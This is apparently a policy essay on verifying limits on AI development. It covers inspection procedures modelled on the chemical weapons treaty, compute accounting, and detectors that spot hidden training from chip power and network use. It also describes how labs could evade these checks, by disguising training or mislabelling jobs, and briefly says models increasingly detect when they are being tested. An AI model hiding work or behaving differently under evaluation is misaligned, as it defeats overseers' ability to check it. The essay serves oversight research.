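| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The country learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| By hour 12 | The country starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| By hour 24 | The country accepts the requested perimeter or proposes a wider one |
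| By hour 36 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and start watching the exits themselves |
| By hour 108 | The inspectors get access inside |
| Up to 84 hours of inspection | The inspectors leave, unless the country agrees to an extension |
| 72 hours after their return | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The country receives a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits the final report |

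A country that uses all the time it is allowed can keep inspectors out for five days after it learns the location. During the wait, inspectors can take air, soil and waste water samples just outside the perimeter. They can also check lorries leaving the site, but not people or private cars. In one exercise at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift. The inspectors could check only the tankers and the large lorries carrying drums, so somebody could easily have taken incriminating documents out by car.

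The final report covers what the inspectors found and how far the inspected country cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether that country broke the treaty, and whether the requesting country abused its right to ask for an inspection. If the requesting country did abuse that right, the Council can consider making it pay part of the cost.

### Managed access

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the host country negotiate how much the inspectors may see, an arrangement called managed access. The host can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of rooms at random to inspect. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

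A host may limit access for reasons of national security, but not to hide a violation. If it withholds something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspected breach, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. A host can meet this duty and still fail to convince the inspectors, who can then only report that the question remains open.

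OPCW inspectors should start with the least intrusive method wherever possible and use more intrusive ones only when necessary. They may not keep irrelevant material, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation.

Random selection protects most of a site, but the chance of finding something illegal depends on how many rooms contain it. Participants in Tucker's workshop discussed an invented case in which inspectors could enter five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. If one room held banned work, the inspectors would have a one in three chance of choosing it, and if three rooms did, they would have about a 74% chance of choosing at least one. Some participants thought the method was wrong for this building, because it works best when all the rooms look alike and serve the same purpose, as in a row of storage bunkers. Several would have let the inspectors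 walk past all 15 open doors before choosing five.

### What the exercises showed

By 2002 at least eight countries had held trial inspections. British officials concluded from theirs that they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They advised hosts not to guess at answers they did not know, and found that a host who seemed too helpful made inspectors suspicious. These trials are good evidence that a careful host can protect its secrets, but weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a violator. Tucker reports that managed access offers inspectors few if any benefits.

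In chemical analysis, protecting trade secrets limits what inspectors can learn. The OPCW's equipment uses "blinding" software that hides some of the results. At the strictest setting, it reports only whether one of the most tightly controlled chemicals is present. The chemist can't see how well the sample matched, or even whether the machine is working properly. A new nerve agent that is not on the treaty's lists would not show up. The workshop suggested that inspectors offer to carry out the full analysis while the host watches.

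The inspectors would also be short of time and expertise. They could analyse only about five to seven samples on site. In a Brazilian exercise, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about 75% of what they heard. The OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing in 2002, and an inspection of an AI laboratory would fail without them. Most trials had used teams of about ten people, while the workshop's hypothetical inspection of a large chemical complex needed 30.

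The participants thought inspectors could at most hope to find a "whiff of cordite", meaning a set of discrepancies that the host could not explain. They did not expect inspectors to find filled chemical shells, because a guilty country would refuse to open the building, which would do it less political harm than being caught.

### Why no country has requested one

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

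A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal what its spies know, and the accused country may demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim they cleared it. Members also have gentler options, and over the past decade they have asked the OPCW for other kinds of missions, including in Syria, Iraq and Ukraine, after the use or threatened use of chemical weapons.

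*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching airstrikes. An inspection would have been a more lawful way to examine the suspected sites. But Syria could have kept inspectors out of a building for days, and the strikes were also meant to punish Syria, which an inspection could not do.

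It is hard to say whether the unused power deters anyone. Some governments may have avoided building secret plants because an inspection was possible. Others may have concluded after nearly 30 years that nobody would ever request one. Judging by their preparations, many members don't expect an inspection soon. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies.

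### How American law makes room for inspectors

The treaty allows a country to take account of its own constitutional rules on searches. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title requires the government to ask the site's owner for consent first. The owner can refuse for any reason or none, and the government then needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. A judge must issue the warrant promptly if the site is on the declared list and the OPCW chose it by the normal procedure.

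A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, and therefore evidence of a crime. The government has to give the judge the requesting country's evidence along with any of its own, which could be awkward if the evidence came from a foreign spy. The government can normally make its case without the owner present, which keeps the evidence from the suspect. Tucker notes that if a site has several owners and all refuse, the government needs a separate warrant for each. In an AI case, the laboratory, the cloud company and the owner of the data centre could all be different businesses.

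If a judge refuses the warrant, the treaty still obliges the United States to try to answer the suspicion another way. American law also lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. This power is hard to reconcile with Article IX, which obliges every member to permit challenge inspections and lets it protect secrets only during them.

Unless the treaty requires otherwise, the American rules also exclude financial, personnel and research data from inspection. Chemical inspectors can manage without most of this data because they can examine barrels and pipes instead. An AI law with the same exclusions would keep inspectors from seeing most of the records they need.

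### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. A draft protocol, drawn up over more than six years of negotiation, would have required members to declare certain sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

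American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger defence and commercial secrets. Both objections had some merit. A plant that makes vaccine one week could make a weapon the next, and staff can clean a fermentation tank before inspectors arrive. Drug companies worried about their production strains, the microbes they breed to make their products. A competitor could regrow a stolen strain from a few cells, much as someone who steals a model's parameters has the whole model.

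Supporters, including the members of the European Union, replied that the draft let the host control what inspectors saw on routine visits, and that the chemical industry was already subject to inspections. They expected declarations and visits to make a secret programme harder to hide, since its managers would have to keep a false story consistent for years, but they did not claim that inspectors would catch every violation. Some also complained that the draft was weak partly because American negotiators had insisted on protections for industry and defence.

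The two American objections were hard to satisfy together, because giving inspectors more access to catch cheats would also have exposed more secrets. I think the doubt about detection was the stronger objection, since the hosts' control over routine visits would have protected most secrets. But a weak inspection system might still have been better than none. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada and a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials said both projects were defensive, and a declaration and a visit might have helped them show this.

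### Graded access to an AI laboratory

The chemical treaty's rule of starting with the least intrusive method could also work in an AI laboratory. The sequence below, which no law prescribes, is an invented example of how inspectors could apply that rule.

Inspectors begin with a written question and take each further step only if the question is still unanswered. For example, they might ask whether a laboratory used more than 10²⁵ FLOP between March and August to train a model that is missing from its declared list.

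Inspectors would first have to secure the records. A laboratory could delete its logs in minutes, so the treaty's five days would be far too long. On receiving notice, the laboratory could compute a cryptographic hash of its logs and send it to the inspectors. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and in practice it reveals nothing about the contents of a large log. Inspectors could use it to detect later changes, but not to tell whether the log was already false when it was hashed.

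| Step | What inspectors learn | What secret they might see | How to limit exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job summaries | The dates, size and stated purpose of each large job | Research priorities and the timing of the next model | Use code names and rounded figures |
| Logs | Whether jobs were connected and the summaries were accurate | Staff names, experiment settings and failed ideas | Replace each name with the same pseudonym throughout, and cover the settings |
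| Code read on site | Whether a job changed a model's parameters | Training methods and architecture | Admit one inspector, use an offline computer and allow no copies |
| Interviews | Who ordered the work, and why | Future plans and private matters | Agree on the topics and keep managers out of the room |
| Model tests | What the model can do | Unreleased abilities | Run fixed tasks on the laboratory's machines and report only the results that matter |

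In this example, the summaries list 400 large jobs, of which 388 match declared work. The other 12 are labelled "evaluation", but each used 6,000 chips for three weeks. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% efficiency, each job used about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the limit. Evaluations rarely need that much compute, so the inspectors have a reason to ask for logs.

The inspectors should ask for the logs of these 12 jobs and of 28 others chosen at random, so that the laboratory can't tell which ones they suspect. The logs show that four of the 12 loaded a released model and saved no new version, which fits the label, so the inspectors need no more information about them. Each of the other eight started from a file that the previous one had saved. Together, these eight jobs used about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the limit. The laboratory replies that the files contain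 only test results.

To check this, an inspector needs to read only the code that loads the model, changes its parameters and saves the result. The laboratory can cover the rest, but the inspector should pick a few covered passages at random for the laboratory to reveal, because it might have hidden something relevant. The inspector should also check that this code is what ran, for instance by comparing its hash with one recorded in the job log.

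If the laboratory refuses to show any code, it should offer other proof, as the treaty requires of a host. It could run a program that compares the saved files and reports only whether the parameters changed. The inspectors should first try the program on one job known to be training and one known to be a test, because they couldn't otherwise tell whether it works.

If the parameters did change, the laboratory trained an undeclared model, which settles the original question. The inspectors would need a new written question, such as whether anyone mislabelled the jobs on purpose, before starting interviews. They would test the model only if its abilities mattered, for example if the laboratory claimed it was too weak to do the work described in staff messages.

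Inspectors can also test models in steps, with more access at each one. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes levels of access from "black-box", where evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs, to "white-box", where they see everything. At an intermediate level, evaluators can run any process on a model without copying its parameters. Inspectors could start with black-box tests if they can confirm that the laboratory has not substituted a different model. For deeper tests, Tlaie and Farrell suggest safeguards such as secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer) and confidentiality agreements. In March 2025 they considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. Since then, METR and Apollo have begun working on laboratories' own computers.

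Moving step by step gives staff time to agree on a story before the interviews. Chemical inspectors plan to hold interviews and analyse samples at the same time, since they have only 84 hours. AI inspectors could hold short interviews on the first day with everyone who started a large job, and save the sensitive questions for later. They should also be able to skip a step, for example when somebody has started deleting files, as long as they record why. The treaty allows this, since it requires inspectors to begin with the least intrusive methods only "wherever possible".

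The inspectors' report should list what the laboratory withheld and what it offered instead. If the laboratory withheld the code and its comparison program failed the trial, the inspectors could not tell whether the eight jobs were training a model. They should report that the question is still open because of the laboratory's refusal, without treating that refusal as proof of a hidden model.

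## Using compute records to find undeclared training

Inspectors who start from a laboratory's list of jobs need a way to check that the list is complete. Compute accounting compares the work that the laboratory's chips could have done with the work it declared. It resembles the material balance that the UN Commission attempted for Iraq's growth medium, but it tracks chip time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents it as a way for a developer to prove that it has not trained a model in secret. If the developer can verify every job in its data centres, and the jobs add up to the centres' full capacity, no capacity was left for a secret training run.

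Most research on compute accounting concerns treaties between governments. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the same methods could be used to check companies under domestic law. They also warn that most of the methods they describe need years of development.

### Building the account

The auditor first counts the chips the laboratory owns or rents. Sales invoices show what it bought, cloud bills show what it rented, and a physical count shows what is in the building. The suppliers' copies of the invoices and bills are the most reliable.

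Auditors can use electricity use as a rough check on the chip count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW). A site with 100,000 should therefore draw about 100 MW. If it steadily draws 130 MW, the auditor should look for more chips, although inefficient cooling could also explain the difference.

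The second step is to estimate capacity. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 H100s, each of which performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, 40% of the theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so together the chips can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year.

This estimate is sensitive to the 40% figure. If the chips ran at 42% instead, they did about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (5%) more work than the auditor estimated. Repeated calculations cause a similar problem, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also discusses. To save memory, training software often recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them. A run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP without recalculation might therefore use 1.5 × 10²⁵. The auditor can avoid both problems by keeping the main account in chip-hours and converting to FLOP only at the end. The laboratory in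 this example has 876 million chip-hours a year.

The third step is to list the declared jobs and subtract them. The figures below are invented.

| Use | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 350 | 40% |
| Running models for customers | 300 | 34% |
| Declared experiments and internal use | 120 | 14% |
| Idle time and repairs | 70 | 8% |
| Failed jobs | 18.5 | 2% |
| Unexplained | 17.5 | 2% |

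The auditor then checks a sample of the declared jobs and investigates the unexplained remainder. Here the remainder is a 2% gap in the laboratory's records, equal to 2,000 chips working all year or 24,000 chips working for a month. It could provide about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, so the gap could contain an entire training run of that size. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is only a historical yardstick.

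### Rerunning part of a training run

An auditor can check a declared training run by repeating a small part of it. The auditor loads a saved copy of the partly trained model, trains it on the same data for the same number of steps, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

The laboratory must not know in advance which parts the auditor will choose. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer divides the run into segments and records hashes of the saved copies. A random number that nobody could have known earlier then determines which segments the verifier will rerun. *OVIG* (2026) also has the developer commit to its saved training states before the draw, so it cannot change them afterwards.

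If a share *f* of the segments is false and the auditor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of choosing at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If a fifth of a declared run never happened, 14 checks have a 96% chance of including a false segment. If only 1% is false, the auditor needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance. Sampling therefore works well for finding a large false entry, which a company would need to hide a large secret run.

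A true declaration can still produce a mismatch, because different chips round numbers and order their additions differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a calculation that produces 0 on one type of Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. These small differences can build up during training, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance. *SciCheck* compares the size of the mismatch with how much the model changed during the segment.

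Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) show in *OPEN-1B* that a developer can remove these differences. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters using software that fixes the order of every addition, the random numbers and the sequence of training data. Anyone can replay a step on one ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. The method is somewhat slower, and the developer has to build it in from the start, so an auditor could not use it on past training runs that lacked it. All the researchers work for Gensyn, the company that makes the software.

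Rerunning jobs also exposes secrets. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking fine-tuning, lets the auditor inspect the model, its saved copies and the training data. A leading laboratory would probably refuse to let these leave its premises. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, but call this a "tall order".

An exact match confirms that the declared work happened, but the chips could have done other work as well. The auditor should therefore compare the time each segment takes to rerun with the time in the job log, and ask for an explanation if the original run was much slower.

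### Recognising training from power and network use

Auditors also need to check chips that the laboratory says were idle or serving customers. During training, a chip repeats a cycle of processing a batch of data, calculating how to improve the model, and updating its parameters. Running a finished model involves no updates, so the two activities leave different patterns in a chip's power use.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest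 disguised jobs. The method also assumes that nobody can tamper with the readings, but a laboratory that controls the software might be able to.

An outside sensor avoids that assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished between training AI models, running them and doing non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training. A classifier that had not been trained on the disguise being tested detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

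Both classifiers learn from examples of training, so training disguised in a new way may get past them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested a monitor that compares an H200's supply current with recordings of the declared work and flags anything different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in its main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

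If that false alarm rate held for every chip, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The rate is unreliable, though, because it is based on a single alarm. An auditor could also ignore alarms that did not occur on many chips at once, since a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. But none of these physical experiments used more than eight chips at a time, so nobody has shown that this filtering would work.

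Kimpson's method also depends on a clean reference recording. If the auditor forgets to record one type of declared work, the monitor raises constant alarms and the mistake is obvious. But if the laboratory trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and fail to flag it. The auditor can test the monitor with a job known to be training. One faulty version flagged only 0.17% of such work, while the working version flagged all of it. This test does not expose every corrupted recording, so the auditor also needs to control what runs during the recording.

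A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute to get an equally good model.

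These results come from simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm of power use can also set off the detector. In the simulations, the main training run accounted for 90% of the site's AI power use, while several smaller runs continued in the background whether or not the operator was cheating. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a meter could find a secret run that used 2% of a busy site's power.

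Network traffic is another possible clue, because chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would intercept this traffic and compare it with the declared job, but in 2025 they listed both the devices and the analysis as open problems. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections instead. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and a link to the outside that can carry text to customers but is too slow for a large shared training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

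| Method | Tested on | Main result | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerunning | One model with 1.6 billion parameters | Anyone can replay any step exactly | Laboratories that build it in from the start |
| Built-in chip readings | Nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, 43–87% on the hardest jobs | Protection against tampering |
| Current probe and trained classifier | One chip | 97% accuracy, weaker on one disguise | Tests on other chips and large clusters |
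| Current probe and reference recordings | One chip | Caught all 188 hidden episodes | A clean reference and tests on large clusters |
| Building power meter | Simulated data | At least 96% detection without a disguise | Tests at real data centres |
| Network monitoring | No test in these studies | None yet | Suitable devices and a way to analyse the data |

A detector that only recognises training is of little use on chips with declared training jobs. It is most useful on the 370 million chip-hours that the laboratory in the example attributed to customers, idle time and repairs. None of the methods in the table can yet support a finding of concealment by itself, but strong signs of training on chips reported as idle would justify asking for their logs.

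### Explaining the remainder

A remainder can have several innocent causes, and each should leave some evidence:

- Chips sit idle between jobs or during repairs. Power readings should show that they were drawing little electricity.
- A job crashes and loses the work done since its last saved copy, while the log records only the successful restart. Error messages and repair tickets should show the crash.
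- The logging software misses short jobs, or two teams record the same machines differently. The auditor can run a few test jobs and see whether they appear.
- Customers use the chips, but their work is in a separate billing system. The bills should match the missing hours.

Slow hardware can also create a gap if the auditor counts FLOP rather than chip-hours. Every chip in a large training run must wait for the slowest one. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which overheating, busy networks and similar faults cut speed by tens of percent for up to several hours. Normal temperature changes shifted speed by another 1–2% over a day, so warm weather alone could explain a 2% gap in FLOP.

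The auditor should also look at when and where the missing hours occurred. Short gaps scattered across thousands of machines probably come from idle time and crashes. Those causes are much less likely if 24,000 neighbouring chips have no records for the same month. This test will weaken as developers get better at training one model across several distant sites, a trend that Scher and Thiergart consider a serious problem for monitoring.

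Suppose the auditor finds that 9 million of the 17.5 million missing chip-hours were idle, and crashes and customer work account for another 6 million. The remaining 2.5 million could provide at most about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the assumed speed. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the auditor could rule out a secret run of that size on these chips if the other entries are accurate.

Entries for failed jobs matter as much as the compute left unexplained, because a laboratory could record secret training as a failed job and the account would still balance. Iraq's missile declaration balanced in the same way because it included six invented losses.

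### Which projects the accounts can reveal

For the laboratory in the example, a training run at the EU threshold would use about 0.8% of the year's capacity, and a run at the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 8%. An auditor who can explain 95% of the chip-hours could therefore rule out the larger run but not the smaller one. If the laboratory had ten times as many chips, a run at the EU threshold would use 0.08% of its capacity. As companies buy more chips, auditors will need more precise records to find a run of the same size.

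Small experiments use far too little computation to be detected at this precision. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 technical advances used in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computation used in the paper that introduced each one. About half could have been developed on eight H100s or fewer. About half required no more computation than training GPT-2, a model from 2019, which Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts at around 10²¹ FLOP.

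Eight H100s could do that much work in less than four days. This is less than a millionth of the example laboratory's yearly total, and 25,000 such experiments would fit in the unexplained 2%. Even after the auditor reduced the remainder to 2.5 million chip-hours, about 3,600 would still fit.

Barnett's figures probably understate what a whole research programme needs. They cover only pre-training, and they leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an advance built on, and anything that closed laboratories such as OpenAI did not publish. Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to run larger tests, which are easier to detect.

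The experiments are also growing. Barnett found that the computation behind these advances grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter that needed almost none. If that growth continued, a typical advance in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only 0.08% of the example laboratory's capacity and would still fit in the reduced remainder.

Good compute records can reveal a large undeclared training run on known chips. They are unlikely to reveal a small experiment or light fine-tuning that gives an existing model a new ability. They also can't show what a job was for. If staff used a declared model for a secret purpose and recorded the work under an ordinary heading, the chip-hours would still add up. Auditors need other evidence, such as code and interviews, to find such projects.

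### Data centres missing from the accounts

An account of compute use can balance even if it omits an entire data centre, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for the known ones.

Satellite images can reveal large sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

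Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all of the smaller ones, of which there were only four. They acknowledge that their limit of about 10,000 H100s depends on this single study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, they don't think anyone can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

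Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centres. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 MW, according to an estimate quoted by Koopmanschap and Barten, so investigators could check them individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, but millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do.

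Sites below the satellite limit could still reach the EU threshold. At the speed assumed above, even 1,000 H100s could do so in less than ten months.

Supply records can fill some of this gap. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15% of the total, but it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because a few manufacturers make nearly all the chips.

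There is little published evidence on the overall chance of finding a hidden project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing power China could secretly divert in the year before an international agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its 80% range, as quoted in a reader's comment on the group's post *additional research for plan a*, is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of the chips in Epoch's count. The estimate assumes that the United States competently carries out policies that do not yet exist, and the group says it is still very uncertain about its model of covert projects.

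A private company would find it harder than a government to hide a large number of chips, because it has to buy or rent them from businesses that keep their own accounts. An auditor should therefore ask chip makers, server suppliers and cloud providers for a list of everything they supplied to the laboratory and its affiliates, then check that each chip appears at a declared site. If the suppliers delivered 110,000 chips and the laboratory's sites contain 100,000, the auditor needs to find the other 10,000 before relying on the rest of the laboratory's compute records.

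## Proposals to place inspectors inside AI laboratories

People working on a hidden project could provide information that compute records miss. An inspector who works near them may notice something or earn their trust. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI internationally. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections.

A draft treaty from November 2025, a catalogue of methods from June 2026 and a plan for "whole-lab inspection" from August 2026 describe different ways to enforce international limits on AI development, which do not yet exist. The hidden projects inspectors looked for would therefore usually be banned ones, but most of the methods would also suit an audit of a single company.

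### A draft treaty with a possible veto

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of more than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also have to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train.

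The chip limit could not enforce the research ban, because researchers could have developed many of the advances Barnett studied on fewer than 16 chips. The draft therefore also provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations. It estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Ten interviewers who each saw two people a day could interview them all in a year.

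Anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including suppliers and public officials, would get protection. Members could not punish them, and secrecy agreements would not bind them. They and their families could claim asylum. These protections go well beyond current American law, which mostly covers a company's own staff.

The draft treaty requires its council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. This is a weaker rule than the one for chemical weapons, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it. The draft treaty's council would at first consist of the United States and China, so as written, either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The accused country must also approve the inspectors, although the plan is to agree lists of names in advance.

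Once the council approves an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member state can search people and vehicles as they leave. This improves on the chemical weapons rules, but a laboratory would still have time to delete its logs. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which prevents harassment but rules out checking thousands of small data centres at random.

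### Scher's catalogue of methods

Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. He divides them into four groups and ranks the methods within each group by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks. For finding covert projects, he ranks whistleblowers first, followed by two kinds of intelligence gathering, then interviews, then international search warrants. For watching known laboratories, he ranks twelve methods, with AI-assisted code review first, resident auditors second, signed statements by staff sixth, record-keeping tenth and tests for unexplained gains in capability eleventh. No experiment supports the rankings, but Scher explains the main weaknesses of most methods.

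Inspectors could use interviews to learn who is working on what and to find contradictions between colleagues' accounts. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An official in the room could, however, frighten the researcher into silence. Scher and Thiergart would hold interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety. Baker and colleagues would protect secrets by limiting the questions to narrow topics agreed beforehand, but inspectors might then be unable to ask about a project they had never heard of. Including the standard question "Have you worked on any training run that is not on this list?" would avoid this problem.

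Polygraph tests would probably add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be a reason to investigate further.

Under his proposal for warrants, an international judge could authorise a search of buildings, files and computers. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search might find evidence even if everyone stayed silent. The host country would have to consent to the judge's appointment but not necessarily to each search, which could remove the veto in the draft treaty. The method fails if inspectors don't know where to search, if somebody warns the suspects, or if the host country refuses to carry out the warrant.

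The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor similarly based in an AI laboratory would learn its routines and might notice a team that stopped coming to meetings, or a group of chips that nobody would discuss. But the company could move an undisclosed project to another building. Staff can also deceive an inspector in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) mentions an inspection at which a defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. It recommends checking the credentials of company representatives against details submitted in advance.

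A company might more readily agree to keep meeting notes, code changes and job records, and to hand over whatever the inspectors requested. Scher considers this weaker evidence than an auditor's presence. Inspectors have to know what to ask for, and a company can leave a project out of its records from the start. A cryptographically signed ledger of code would reveal later changes, but not code that nobody had entered.

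Signed statements are cheaper still. At least five employees from different divisions would regularly declare that no banned research was active or planned. Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent adversary. The signatories may not know about a hidden project. If ten of a company's 2,000 employees worked on one and inspectors chose five signatories at random, the chance of including any of the ten would be about 2.5%. Inspectors would do better to choose the people who assign chips and approve budgets. A false statement can still help investigators afterwards, because it identifies someone who either lied or was deceived. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports in this way.

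AI-assisted code review could cover far more material than people could read. A program would search the company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not see the surrounding trade secrets. It could find training code that matches no declared project. But inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all its code, and that nobody had tricked the reviewing model or trained it to overlook something. The model might also make mistakes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it analysed the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

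Tests for unexplained gains depend on a freeze in AI development. If a laboratory may not train larger models or improve its methods, a sudden large improvement in a model's performance suggests that somebody has broken the rules. Without a freeze, steady improvement is normal, though an auditor could still ask why a model had gained an ability that none of its declared training seemed to teach. Scher treats a surprising score as a reason to look further, because researchers can't yet predict accurately what a given amount of training will produce and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Inspectors also can't use the test on a model they never receive.

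Reviewing training code might also expose a hidden project indirectly. A small team could develop a new training technique on secret chips, but to build a leading model with it, the team would probably need a large data centre, and most of those would be under inspection. Reviewers who found the unfamiliar technique in the code there could ask where it came from. Scher thinks this check is especially valuable, although it fails if the team also has a large secret data centre.

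He considers unknown data centres the hardest problem. Today a covert project needs both chips and rare human experts, so investigators can look for either. Once AI systems can do most of the research, the project may need only chips. These systems could also write code and develop ideas at the secret site, without leaving traces in any laboratory under inspection.

### Would an insider report it?

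Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Whether anyone reports a project depends on the size and attitudes of the team. If *n* people know about it and each independently has a chance *p* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 50 people and a 2% chance each, that is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. The invented figures below show how quickly the result changes.

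| Situation | People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 2% | 64% |
| Small team | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| Fear of punishment | 50 | 0.5% | 22% |
| Small, frightened team | 10 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Rewards and protection | 50 | 4% | 87% |
| Shared loyalty | 50 | 2% on average | 20% |

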